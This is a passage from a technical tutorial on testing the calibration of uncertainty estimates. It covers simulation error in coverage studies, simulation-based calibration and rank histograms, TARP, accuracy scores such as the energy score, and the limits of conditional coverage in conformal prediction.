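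Rearranging the formula gives the number of runs needed for a chosen standard error, *n* = *c*(1 − *c*)/SE². A standard error of 1 point at 90% coverage takes 900 runs. Morris and colleagues calculate that a standard error of half a point takes 1,900 runs at 95% coverage and 10,000 in the worst case, when true coverage is 50%. Since the true coverage is unknown in advance, *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (2024) suggests assuming a value, using the worst case, or running a small pilot study and taking the coverage closest to 50%. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found that 93 did not mention the standard errors of their results, and only 4 of the 87 that stated a number of runs justified it.

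Ignoring sampling error makes results look more decisive than they are. Huang and colleagues tested confidence intervals at one input with 100 runs per setting, and they print a result in bold if the measured coverage reaches the nominal level. A method whose 95% intervals have exactly 95% coverage still has a 38% chance of covering the truth in 94 or fewer runs and not being bolded. The dropout baseline's 93% with two inputs and 128 training points is therefore no evidence against it. Its 86% with 16 inputs and 512 training points is four standard errors below 95%, which is hard to attribute to chance.

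Their results also show that pooling independent runs can reveal a small but consistent error. One of their own methods, a form of the bootstrap that needs little computation, has measured coverage between 94% and 99% for its 90% intervals in all 16 combinations of dimension and sample size in the main experiment. Average coverage over 1,600 runs is about 97%, with a standard error under 1 point, so these intervals are too wide. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the definition of a valid confidence interval. Morris and colleagues point out that one accepted definition requires at least the nominal coverage, while Neyman's original one requires exactly that coverage. Huang and colleagues use the "at least" definition, which is looser than calibration as defined earlier.

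A comparison of two methods should use the same simulated datasets for both. An unusually hard dataset then hurts both methods, so much of the sampling error cancels. If two methods each cover the truth 90% of the time and use separate sets of 100 datasets, the difference between their coverage rates has a standard error of 4.2 points. If they share the datasets and disagree on only 4 of the 100, the standard error falls to 2 points.

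### Testing many inputs at once

When coverage is tested at each input separately, some inputs will look bad by chance. Suppose that confidence intervals have exactly 90% coverage at each of 100 test inputs. After 100 runs, each input has about a 2% chance of showing coverage of 83% or less, so on average about two of them will. Reporting only the worst input can therefore suggest a problem where none exists.

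A simple way to limit false alarms is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of inputs. For a 5% chance of any false alarm among 100 inputs, each input is tested at 0.05%, which means ignoring deviations smaller than about 3.5 standard errors. That is roughly 10 percentage points with 100 runs and 3.3 with 1,000. The method is safe but strict, particularly when coverage estimates at neighbouring inputs rise and fall together. For the same reason, a dip across ten neighbouring inputs is not ten separate pieces of evidence. With simulated data, a better remedy is to pick the suspicious region from one set of runs and then test only that region with new runs.

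Sampling error also inflates the squared-deviation score. At an input where a confidence interval has coverage *c*, the expected squared deviation with *n* runs is the true squared deviation plus *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*. With 100 runs, a perfect 80% confidence interval would therefore score 0.0016 on average instead of zero. Subtracting *ĉ*(1 − *ĉ*)/(*n* − 1) at each input, where *ĉ* is the measured coverage, removes this excess on average. The excess is smaller for prediction intervals that use the exact formula.

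A stricter test is whether the intervals contain the true function at all inputs at once, which is called simultaneous coverage. Sluijterman notes that there is very little work on it in machine learning. Intervals that are correct at each input usually fail this test, although the line through the origin is an exception. If ten inputs had independent errors and 90% coverage each, all ten intervals would contain the truth in only 35% of runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) tests bands designed for simultaneous coverage on a grid of points, with between 200 and 2,000 runs in each main setting. Each run gives a single yes or no for the whole grid, so there is no worst input to pick out afterwards.

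### What the original experiments found

Sluijterman and colleagues tried the procedure on the bootstrap and Monte Carlo dropout. Their bootstrap trained 50 networks on each simulated dataset, and dropout made 100 predictions at each input. They tuned dropout's two settings, including its noise level, until its 68% prediction intervals had the right coverage on held-out data. Each experiment used 100 simulated datasets, so the bootstrap alone required 5,000 trained networks. Reducing the standard error to 1 percentage point at 90% coverage would take 900 datasets, and therefore 45,000 networks.

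With even noise, the prediction intervals' coverage on the test set looked right in every run, even though the confidence intervals were badly wrong at many inputs. Part of the error came from a mistake that Sluijterman later explained. The bootstrap's confidence intervals used the spread of single networks, although the prediction was the average of all 50, and this often made the intervals too wide.

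The next experiment used the same function with the uneven noise described earlier, which is largest at both ends of the range. Both methods assumed constant noise. For 90% prediction intervals, average test-set coverage was 0.86 for the bootstrap and 0.83 for dropout, so the bootstrap looked better. But dropout had the better score, at 0.005 compared with 0.011 for the bootstrap.

The reversal occurs because the score depends on both the average coverage and how much coverage varies across inputs. The bootstrap's average coverage was 4 points too low, which contributes only 0.0016 to its score of 0.011. The rest is variance, since its coverage varied across inputs with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Dropout's average coverage was 7 points too low, which accounts for nearly all of its score. Its intervals were too narrow by a similar amount everywhere, while the bootstrap's were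 too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

To check how much of this the constant-noise assumption would cause by itself, we can take a model that has the exact true function and constant noise with the correct average variance (a standard deviation of 0.198). By the exact formula, its 90% intervals cover almost 100% of outcomes in the middle of the range and 65% at both ends. The average over the range is still 90%, and the score is 0.012, about the same as the bootstrap's. So even a perfect estimate of the function would not have improved the bootstrap's score much.

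**A sparse middle region.** This experiment again used even noise, but with the two-peaked distribution of inputs described earlier, which left few of the 250 training points in the middle of the range. On one dataset, 80% prediction intervals covered 0.868 of the test outcomes for the bootstrap and 0.831 for dropout, so dropout was closer to the target. However, the bootstrap's confidence intervals were correctly wider in the sparse region and narrower where data were plentiful, while dropout's were the reverse. Over 100 datasets, both methods covered a reasonable fraction of test outcomes, but dropout's confidence intervals still had poor coverage in the sparse region. Sluijterman suspects this is because the function is close to zero there. Switching off parts of a network whose output is near zero may change the output very little, however much data is nearby. If so, the width of dropout's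 intervals depends partly on how far the function is from zero, which has nothing to do with uncertainty.

The last experiment used the semi-synthetic Boston Housing data, with random forests as the truth. The data were split into 366 rows for training, 100 for testing and 40 for estimating the bootstrap's noise level. In most runs, the 80% prediction intervals covered slightly more than 80% of the test set, but at almost every individual input they were either too wide or too narrow. The confidence intervals were worse, with the bootstrap scoring 0.147 (a typical deviation of 38 points from the nominal 80%) and dropout scoring 0.042 (about 20 points). Dropout's confidence intervals were also more than twice as wide on average (0.884 against 0.378).

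Sluijterman and colleagues published a journal version in *Neural Networks* in 2024, and Sluijterman's thesis contains revised experiments. These train the networks for twice as long and replace Monte Carlo dropout with concrete dropout, which learns its own dropout rate and estimates the noise separately at each input.

| Experiment and measure | Bootstrap, 2021 | Dropout, 2021 | Bootstrap, 2025 | Dropout, 2025 |
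|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven noise: score of 90% prediction intervals | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| Sparse middle: test-set coverage of 80% prediction intervals, one dataset | 0.868 | 0.831 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Boston Housing: score of 80% prediction intervals | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Boston Housing: score of 80% confidence intervals | 0.147 | 0.042 | 0.147 | 0.15 |

The main lesson, that better test-set coverage doesn't guarantee better confidence intervals, still holds. With uneven noise, the new dropout scored ten times better than the bootstrap, yet the bootstrap's average test-set coverage was still slightly closer to 90%. In the sparse-middle experiment, dropout again had better test-set coverage but less sensible confidence intervals than the bootstrap.

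In the revision, dropout's large advantage for confidence intervals on the housing data disappeared, and its small advantage for prediction intervals became a small disadvantage. The revision changed the dropout method, the training time and the simulated truth (its forests had a maximum depth of 15, up from 3), so it is impossible to say which change was responsible. I would not use either set of housing results to decide which method is better in general, because a score from this procedure applies only to one combination of method, training settings and simulated truth.

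Later work by the same three researchers supports testing confidence intervals directly. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), they simulated 100 new datasets from each of several benchmarks and compared a new ensemble method with three existing ones. Most prediction intervals had similar scores, but the new method's confidence intervals had clearly lower scores in all but two cases.

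The procedure also works for time series. Sluijterman simulated 100 versions of a monthly record of airline passengers, trained two methods on the first 80% of each, and measured coverage for each later month. For an ensemble that outputs prediction intervals directly, coverage was very high just after the training period and declined in later months. A single coverage fraction for the whole test period would have hidden this decline.

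Real data can replace the simulation if the dataset is extremely large. Sluijterman suggests splitting it into one test set and 100 separate training sets. The model can then be trained on each set without an invented function, but this method can only test prediction intervals.

### Wrong centre or wrong width

Low coverage at an input does not show what caused it. In the revised sparse-middle experiment, both methods were biased where data were scarce, meaning that their average prediction over the runs differed substantially from the truth. Neither method allows for bias in its intervals, so making the stated uncertainty match the spread of the predictions would not have fixed the coverage.

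Morris and colleagues propose separating the two causes by averaging the model's predictions at the input over all runs, then counting how often the confidence interval contains that average instead of the true value. They call this bias-eliminated coverage. If it is close to nominal while ordinary coverage is low, the intervals have the right width but are centred in the wrong place. If both are low, the intervals are too narrow, whether or not there is also a bias.

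Suppose a model's estimates of electricity use at −15 °C are 3 kWh too low on average and have a standard deviation of 3 kWh. A 90% confidence interval that allows for this scatter but not the bias extends 4.9 kWh on either side of the estimate. It contains the model's average estimate in 90% of runs but the true average in only 74%, calculated as for the shifted prediction interval above. More data can reduce coverage further. If four times as many days halve the scatter but leave the bias unchanged, the interval shrinks to 2.5 kWh on either side and contains the true average in only 36% of runs. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend testing several sample sizes whenever there may be a bias.

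Some researchers test whether the interval covers a smoothed version of the function instead of *f* itself. Methods that smooth the data accept some bias in exchange for less scatter, and *On regression with estimated covariates and conditional effects given the propensity score* (2026) argues that their confidence intervals should be read as intervals for the smoothed function. It fixes the amount of smoothing at the median choice from 50 pilot runs, then measures coverage of the smoothed function. This fairly tests whether the stated uncertainty matches the scatter. But someone who wants to know the average electricity use on a very cold day needs an interval for *f* itself, and smoothing can move the estimate furthest from *f* where the function bends sharply or the data run out.

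## Testing the whole predictive distribution

A coverage test checks intervals at a few nominal levels, but calibration requires the intervals at every level to contain the true value as often as that level states. When a model outputs a full distribution, one can test all the levels together by converting each prediction and its true value into a number between 0 and 1.

### The probability integral transform

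For a predicted cumulative distribution *F*, *F*(*y*) is the probability of an outcome at or below *y*. The probability integral transform (PIT) evaluates *F* at the true value, giving *u* = *F*(*y*). In the electricity example, the forecast for a day at 0 °C is normal with mean 52 kWh and standard deviation 5 kWh. If the house uses 57 kWh, one standard deviation above the mean, the PIT value is 0.84.

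If the prediction is right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a continuous outcome *Y* and any *p* between 0 and 1, the proof takes one line:

P(*u* ≤ *p*) = P(*F*(*Y*) ≤ *p*) = P(*Y* ≤ *F*⁻¹(*p*)) = *F*(*F*⁻¹(*p*)) = *p*.

The second step requires only that *F* is increasing. The third requires the prediction to be correct, meaning that outcomes follow *F*. If outcomes follow some other distribution *G*, the result is *G*(*F*⁻¹(*p*)), which generally differs from *p*.

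Suppose the model gives a standard deviation of 2.5 kWh when the true one is 5 kWh. Its 90% interval then extends 4.1 kWh, or 0.82 true standard deviations, on either side of the mean, and 41% of outcomes fall outside it. Those outcomes have PIT values below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 10% of all outcomes would have such values if the predictive distribution were correct.

A central 90% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95, so a histogram of PIT values shows the coverage of every central interval. It also shows errors that don't affect the coverage of those intervals. Suppose the density of the PIT values falls linearly from 2 at the left end to 0 at the right. Every central interval then has the right coverage, because the excess of low values makes up for the shortage of high ones, but 75% of outcomes are below the predicted median instead of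 50%.

The climatological forecaster at the start passed a PIT histogram check. As with coverage, PIT values from a single trained model share its errors, so a lopsided histogram may reflect one unlucky training dataset. To test the uncertainty about the true function, one evaluates the model's cumulative distribution for the function at *f*(*x*) and repeats the training, as for confidence intervals.

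### Simulation-based calibration

Many Bayesian methods produce random draws from a posterior and no formula for *F*. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) replaces the PIT value with the rank of the true parameter among these draws. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior. This is the truth.
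2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the method under test on the dataset and take *L* draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many draws are below the truth. This is the rank, from 0 to *L*.
5. Repeat many times and check whether all ranks are equally common.

Repeating the test with new true values is essential because faulty code can look better than correct code on a single dataset. Talts and colleagues give an example in which a parameter and its measurement error both have a variance of 1. If the true parameter is 0 and the measurement is 2.1, the correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so its 80% interval misses the truth. Faulty code that sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.2, so its 80% interval contains the truth.

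The ranks are uniform because, given the data, the truth is one more draw from the correct posterior. The truth and *L* independent draws from that posterior are therefore *L* + 1 interchangeable values, and the truth is equally likely to hold any rank among them. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical software Stan, bases its test on this fact.

In the electricity example with three days of data, the true average was 55 kWh and the posterior had mean 53 and standard deviation 2. If four posterior draws are 50.8, 52.9, 54.1 and 56.3, three of them are below the true average, so its rank is 3. Over many simulations, each of the ranks 0 to 4 should occur 20% of the time.

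Because ranks are whole numbers, the expected coverage may differ slightly from the nominal level. *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog* (2026), which tests a network that infers the properties of double stars, uses 50 draws and so has 51 possible ranks. The central 90% band contains 45 of them, so a perfect posterior would have an expected coverage of 88.2%. With 99 draws there are 100 possible ranks, so a band of 90 ranks gives an expected coverage of exactly 90%.

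Draws that equal the truth can distort the rank. If a parameter can only be 0 or 1 and the truth is 0, no draw can be below the truth, so the rank is 0 however good the posterior is. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) solves this by choosing at random among the tied positions. If 30 draws are below the truth and 10 are equal to it, the rank is a random whole number from 30 to 40.

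Correlated draws are a problem for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the random walk described earlier. If the walk hardly moves, all the draws are nearly the same, and the truth is either above or below all of them. The histogram then has spikes at both ends, even if the walk would eventually visit the right values. The usual remedy is thinning, which means keeping only, say, every tenth draw so that the remaining draws are roughly independent. Talts and colleagues choose the gap between kept draws using the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well. Neural posterior estimators usually produce independent draws, so they don't need thinning.

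### Reading the histogram

The shape of a rank histogram suggests what kind of error the method has made. The table shows what happens to the histogram when the correct posterior is normal and the method gets either its spread or its centre wrong.

| Error in the posterior | Truths in lowest tenth of ranks | Truths in middle tenth | Truths in highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
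| Half the correct spread | 26% | 5% | 26% | U |
| Twice the correct spread | 0.5% | 20% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Centre too high by one standard deviation | 39% | 6% | 1% | Slopes down to the right |

The direction of a slope is easy to misread. If the posterior is too high, most draws are above the truth, so low ranks are too common.

The average rank is a poor substitute for the histogram because it can be in the middle whether the histogram is U-shaped or hump-shaped. *Generative Modeling* (2025) tests a posterior for an Ebola model on 2,000 simulated epidemics with 500 draws each. The average rank was close to the expected 250 for every parameter, but a test on the full histogram rejected uniformity for three parameters and was borderline for a fourth.

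A bad histogram also doesn't show which part of the procedure is at fault. In one experiment by Talts and colleagues, the simulation drew a regression slope from a prior with standard deviation 10, while the fitted model assumed 1. The computation was accurate, but the histogram was U-shaped because the model's prior was too narrow. A U shape can also appear if the posterior is centered too high for some datasets and too low for others.

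SBC detected that error only because the simulation and the model used different priors. If both use the same wrong prior, the ranks are uniform. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (2026) makes this point about priors learned from old image reconstructions. SBC would reject such a prior only at its false-alarm rate, which is 5% of the time for a test at the 5% level.

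### A band for the whole curve

A histogram's appearance depends on its bins. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per bin, which means 50 bins for 1,000 simulations. It helps if the number of possible ranks divides evenly by the number of bins, as with 999 draws, which give 1,000 possible ranks, and 20 bins. Even so, the number of bins can change the result. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, plot the same 250 values with 20 bins and with 50. Every bar is inside its 95% band with 20 bins, but at least one falls outside with 50. Each band applies to a single bar, so when there are many bars, at least one often falls outside by chance.

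Their alternative is to plot the cumulative curve, which gives the fraction of values at or below each point *z*. For uniform values, this curve should follow the diagonal. The number of values at or below *z* follows a binomial distribution with *N* trials and probability *z*, which gives a band for each point separately. To get a band for the whole curve, they do the following:

1. Simulate many sets of *N* uniform values and compute the curve for each.
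2. For each curve, find how wide the separate bands must be to contain all of it.
3. Choose the width that contains 95% of the curves.

The curve for a correct method then has a 5% chance of leaving the band anywhere. Subtracting the diagonal from the curve makes small departures easier to see. If the posterior is too narrow, the resulting curve is above zero on the left and below zero on the right.

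The cumulative curve can also show errors that are hard to see in a histogram. Talts and colleagues used 1,000 simulations to test a fast approximate method on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. All the histogram bars were inside their bands, but the curve showed slightly too many low ranks.

Larger errors take fewer simulations to detect. If the predicted spread is half the correct one, about 21% of PIT values fall below 0.05, instead of the expected 5%. With 100 simulations, that difference is about seven standard errors. If the spread is 10% too small, the share is 6.9%, and it takes about 1,100 simulations for the difference from 5% to reach three standard errors.

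### Several parameters at once

Running SBC on each parameter separately can miss errors in how the parameters vary together. Modrák and colleagues showed this with two parameters whose correlation is 0.8 in the correct posterior. They tested a faulty posterior that had the right distribution for each parameter but no correlation between them. Both parameters had uniform ranks, but the ranks of their sum and difference soon revealed the error.

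Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, frames the general problem as trying to pick out the true parameters when they are hidden among posterior draws. If the posterior is correct, no strategy can do this more often than chance. Any strategy amounts to ranking the candidates and choosing a fixed position in the ranking, so each way of ranking them gives a different test.

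**Highest-density coverage.** This test ranks candidates by their density under the estimated posterior:

1. Draw parameters from the prior and simulate data.
2. Take many draws from the estimated posterior.
3. Compute the posterior density at the truth and at every draw.
4. Record the fraction of draws with a higher density than the truth.
5. Repeat. The coverage at level *c* is the share of simulations in which this fraction is at most *c*.

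The fraction estimates the probability inside the highest-density region whose edge passes through the true value. If the posterior is correct, the fractions are uniform and coverage equals *c* at every level. However, step 3 needs a formula for the density, which many generative networks don't provide. The test also doesn't measure the direction of errors. For one parameter with a symmetric, single-peaked posterior, the highest-density regions are the central intervals, so the test misses the lopsided error described above.

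**Distance to a random point.** Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, propose ranking by distance instead. They call the method TARP, for "tests of accuracy with random points":

1. Rescale the parameters so that their ranges are comparable.
2. Draw parameters from the prior, simulate data, and take many draws from the estimated posterior.
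3. Choose a reference point in the space of parameters.
4. Record the fraction of draws that are closer to the reference point than the truth is.
5. Repeat with new simulations and reference points, then compute coverage from the fractions as before.

Without the rescaling, a parameter measured in large units would dominate the distances. TARP needs only draws, so it works for problems with very many parameters. Lemos and colleagues used it on simulated images of galaxies distorted by gravity, where the unknowns were the 256 pixels of the undistorted image. With 500 simulations, TARP distinguished an exact method from a slightly biased one.

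They also biased each posterior by shifting it by an amount that depended on the true value, chosen so that the errors had the right distribution across all simulations combined. Highest-density coverage cannot detect this bias and came out perfect, while TARP clearly showed it.

The two tests produce different curves for the same error. If a posterior is too narrow, the truth falls in its tails too often, so highest-density coverage is too low at every level. TARP gives too many fractions near 0 and near 1, because most of a narrow posterior is either closer to the reference point than the truth is or farther from it. Its coverage is therefore too high at low levels and too low at high ones. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that a biased posterior can produce a similar pattern, so the curve alone may not distinguish bias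 from overconfidence. Running TARP on single parameters as well as on all of them together can help, as *Robust CMB B-mode analysis with Needlet-ILC and simulation-based inference* (2025) does. An error that appears only in the joint test probably involves the correlations between parameters.

### A posterior that equals the prior passes

A method that always returns the prior, like the network mentioned at the start, passes SBC because the truth and the method's draws both come from the prior. It also has perfect highest-density coverage, and it passes TARP if the reference points don't depend on the data.

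The electricity example shows that this is one of a whole family of failures. The prior for the true average has mean 50 and variance 16, and there are three days of data with noise variance 16. Write *d* for the difference between the three-day average and 50, which has variance 16 + 16/3 = 21.3 over all simulations. The correct posterior has mean 50 + 0.75*d* and variance 4. Now take a method that uses some other weight *w* and centres its posterior on 50 + *wd*. Its error is normal with mean zero and variance

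4 + (0.75 − *w*)² × 21.3.

If the method reports exactly this variance, its PIT values are uniform over all simulations, whatever *w* is. So all four of these posteriors pass, and the table gives their centres for a three-day average of 54:

| Method | Weight *w* | Centre (kWh) | Standard deviation (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 50 | 4 |
| Moves half as far as it should | 0.375 | 51.5 | 2.6 |
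| Correct posterior | 0.75 | 53 | 2 |
| Moves one and a half times as far | 1.125 | 54.5 | 2.6 |

The errors in coverage cancel across datasets. The 90% interval of the method that ignores the data has a 99.9% chance of containing the truth if the three-day average is 50, but only a 32% chance if the average is 60.

This can mislead people who train or correct a model to improve its calibration. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, derive the same kind of family for several parameters. In a problem with eight parameters, they trained an estimator on highest-density coverage alone. It was biased and too wide, but its coverage error was no worse than that of a much more accurate estimator. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) attributes its method's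 good rank histograms partly to settings that pull the posterior towards the prior. Better rank calibration may therefore come with a loss of information.

### Test quantities that depend on the data

Modrák and colleagues show that SBC can detect a posterior equal to the prior, which many researchers had long thought impossible. It can do so only if it ranks a quantity that depends on the data, so ranking the parameters themselves doesn't work. Their most useful alternative is the likelihood, the probability (or density) of the simulated data given the parameters. One computes it at the truth and at every posterior draw, then ranks the truth's value among those of the draws. The ranks are still uniform for a correct posterior, because the truth is interchangeable with the draws once the data are fixed. But draws from the prior usually fit the data worse than the truth does, so the truth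 ranks too high.

In the electricity example, the data have a higher likelihood at the truth than at a random draw from the prior 78% of the time, when it should be 50%. About ten simulations are enough to put the average rank three standard errors too high. For the method that moves half as far as it should, the figure is 67%, and the same test needs just under 30 simulations. The likelihood is less sensitive to the method that moves too far, for which the figure is only 55% and the test would need about 300 simulations.

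Modrák and colleagues found similar differences in their own experiments, which used two parameters:

- When the posterior equalled the prior, the likelihood revealed it after a handful of simulations.
- When the method ignored one of three data points, reliable detection took about 20 simulations.
- When it ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the full dataset showed little even after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error fairly quickly.
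- When the method left out the correlation between the parameters, the likelihood was the first quantity to show a serious problem.

They also prove that some data-dependent quantity can detect any error, namely the correct posterior density divided by the density the method uses. This ratio is impractical as an everyday test because computing it requires the correct posterior, but it helps explain why the likelihood, a large part of the correct density, works so well. The likelihood is weaker when the error lies in the prior. In another of their examples, a mistake in one exponent distorted the prior, and the ranks of the prior density revealed it far sooner than those of the likelihood. They recommend testing every parameter, the likelihood and perhaps a few other quantities, but not many more, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

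If the simulator has no usable formula for the likelihood, one can still rank a quantity that combines a parameter with a summary of the data. In the electricity example, the quantity could be the true average when the three-day average is above 50, and minus the true average otherwise. A method that ignores the data gives ranks for the true average that are too high in the first case and too low in the second. Reversing the sign in the second case makes the ranks too high in both, so the errors no longer cancel.

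TARP's reference points can depend on the data. Lemos and colleagues used 500 simulated datasets of 50 measurements each to test a method that always returned the prior. The method passed when the reference points were chosen independently of the data, but failed when each reference point was the dataset's first measurement plus a random number.

A test can miss an error even when its reference points depend on the data. Suppose two datasets are equally common. With one rule for choosing reference points, the 50% regions contain the truth 70% of the time for the first dataset and 30% for the second, which averages to 50%. With another rule, the figures are 60% and 40%, which also average to 50%. But using the first rule for the first dataset and the second rule for the second gives an average of 55%, which reveals the error. Remy and colleagues, who give this example, therefore split the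 datasets into two groups at random, use a different rule in each group, measure the deviation from uniformity, and average this deviation over many splits. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average deviation is zero only for the correct posterior.

The proof assumes unlimited simulations, draws and splits. *Coverage is not enough* (2026), which tests simulation-based inference in cosmology, makes the same point about ordinary TARP. All three numbers are finite in practice, so passing doesn't guarantee an accurate posterior. Every test here averages over the prior, but *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts SBC to a single observed dataset.

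### Adding a score for accuracy

Because calibration tests can miss an uninformative posterior, it makes sense to report a measure of accuracy next to them. One option is the energy score, which needs only draws and the truth:

energy score = 2 × (average distance from a draw to the truth) − (average distance between two draws).

Lower scores are better. The first term penalizes draws that are far from the truth, and the second rewards spread, so a posterior can't get a good score by being overconfident. On average over simulations, only the correct posterior achieves the lowest score. In the electricity example, all four methods have uniform ranks, but the score is 4.5 kWh for the method that ignores the data, 3.0 for the two that use the wrong weight, and 2.3 for the correct posterior.

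The lowest possible score is unknown without a reference posterior, so a score of 3.0 alone isn't evidence that anything is wrong. The score is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same simulations. Good scores don't guarantee calibration. Remy and colleagues trained networks to minimize the energy score on several imaging problems, and most were still overconfident.

A simpler measure is posterior contraction, which is one minus the ratio of posterior variance to prior variance. It is 0% for the method that ignores the data and 75% for the correct posterior. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents a software library for neural posterior estimation, discusses contraction together with recovery, which is how closely the estimates match the true parameters. Checking contraction, recovery and calibration usually takes hundreds of simulated datasets, but this takes little compute once a network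 is trained because the network doesn't need refitting.

Low contraction can be correct, because some data contain little information. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes two parameters whose joint posterior is barely narrower than the prior and points out that such a posterior can be perfectly calibrated. An overconfident posterior also scores higher on contraction, because it is too narrow.

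*MIRA* (2026) proposes a single score based on how often the truth falls in random regions, given the share of posterior draws in each. Remy and colleagues explain that a calibrated posterior scores 2/3 and that lower values indicate overconfidence. Models are easier to compare with a single score than with a set of coverage curves. But a correct posterior scores 2/3 whether or not the data are informative, so I would also report the energy score.

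## Finding local failures that averages hide

Calibration tests usually pool cases from all inputs, so a model can pass them even if its intervals fail badly in one region. To look for such regions, we can fix one trained model's prediction intervals and check how often each would contain a new outcome at the same input. This coverage is measured over new outcomes, not over repeated training runs.

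### A constant-width interval

A simulated example from Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, has noise that grows towards both ends of the range. Inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise is normal with standard deviation

σ(*x*) = 0.5 + |*x*| + *x*².

Suppose a model predicts the true function exactly but gives every prediction the same interval width. An interval that extends *h* on either side of the true function covers a fraction 2Φ(*h*/σ(*x*)) − 1 of outcomes at *x*. The average coverage over all inputs is 90% when *h* is 2.40.

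| Distance from centre, \|*x*\| | Noise standard deviation | Half-width needed for 90% | Coverage with half-width 2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 94.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.46 | 2.40 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 1.81 | 2.98 | 81% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 4.11 | 66% |

Coverage is correct only where |*x*| is 0.6. It averages 98% where |*x*| is smaller and 78% where it is larger. The simple version of conformal prediction described earlier produces intervals like these and still meets its guarantee.

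A useful summary is the average absolute difference between the coverage at each input and the nominal level. Here that average is 0.093. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this measure on synthetic data, estimating coverage at each test input from 1,000 newly simulated outcomes.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

It would be nice to have a version of conformal prediction whose guarantee held at every input. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no useful version exists without assumptions about the data. The argument is by contradiction:

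1. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input for every data distribution, yet often gives intervals of moderate length on some ordinary distribution.
2. Pick a region of inputs so small that the training data will almost certainly miss it. If the region contains one in 100,000 inputs, 1,000 training points all miss it 99% of the time.
3. Define a new distribution that is the same outside the region but has outcomes spread over an enormous range inside it.
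4. Training data from the two distributions are almost always indistinguishable, so the method still often gives moderate intervals inside the region. Under the new distribution these miss nearly every outcome, which breaks the guarantee.

The enormous range can be as wide as we like, so only infinitely long intervals are safe. Vovk showed that a method with a 90% guarantee must give a prediction set of infinite length at least 90% of the time, at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. This figure can't be raised to 100%, because a useless method that outputs the whole number line with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage everywhere. Inputs that recur are an exception, since a method can base its prediction on just the earlier cases with exactly the same input.

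Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible. In their example, a doctor gives patients ranges for the effect of a drug. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. A natural weaker requirement is correct coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of the population.

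A crude way to guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases is to raise average coverage to 99%. The intervals then miss 1% of all outcomes, so even if every miss fell in a single group of 10%, that group would still have 90% coverage. With normal noise of constant size, this makes the intervals 57% wider than intervals with 90% average coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that when inputs are continuous, no method with this guarantee can do substantially better. The guarantee is hard to meet because it applies to groups of any shape, however contrived.

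Useful guarantees are possible for groups fixed in advance. Lei and Wasserman divide the input range into cells and size the prediction sets separately in each. Vovk does the same for categories and suggests avoiding those with fewer than about 100 cases. Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups, if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. If the data distribution is smooth, coverage at each input can also approach the nominal level as the dataset grows. Confidence intervals for the average or median outcome at an input face similar limits, and *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several impossibility proofs for them.

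We can still measure coverage at each input in a simulation. Real data usually have one outcome per input, so a diagnostic has to combine information from different inputs. The diagnostics below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Coverage within groups

The simplest diagnostic is to divide the test inputs into groups and compute the coverage in each. One can then report the lowest coverage, the gap between the highest and lowest, or the average distance from the nominal level.

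In the constant-width example, five equal bands of |*x*| have coverage of 100%, 99%, 94%, 84% and 72%, from the centre outwards. But if we divide the inputs into negative and positive ones, both groups have 90% coverage. Checking coverage by group therefore reveals the failure only if the groups separate inputs with high coverage from those with low coverage.

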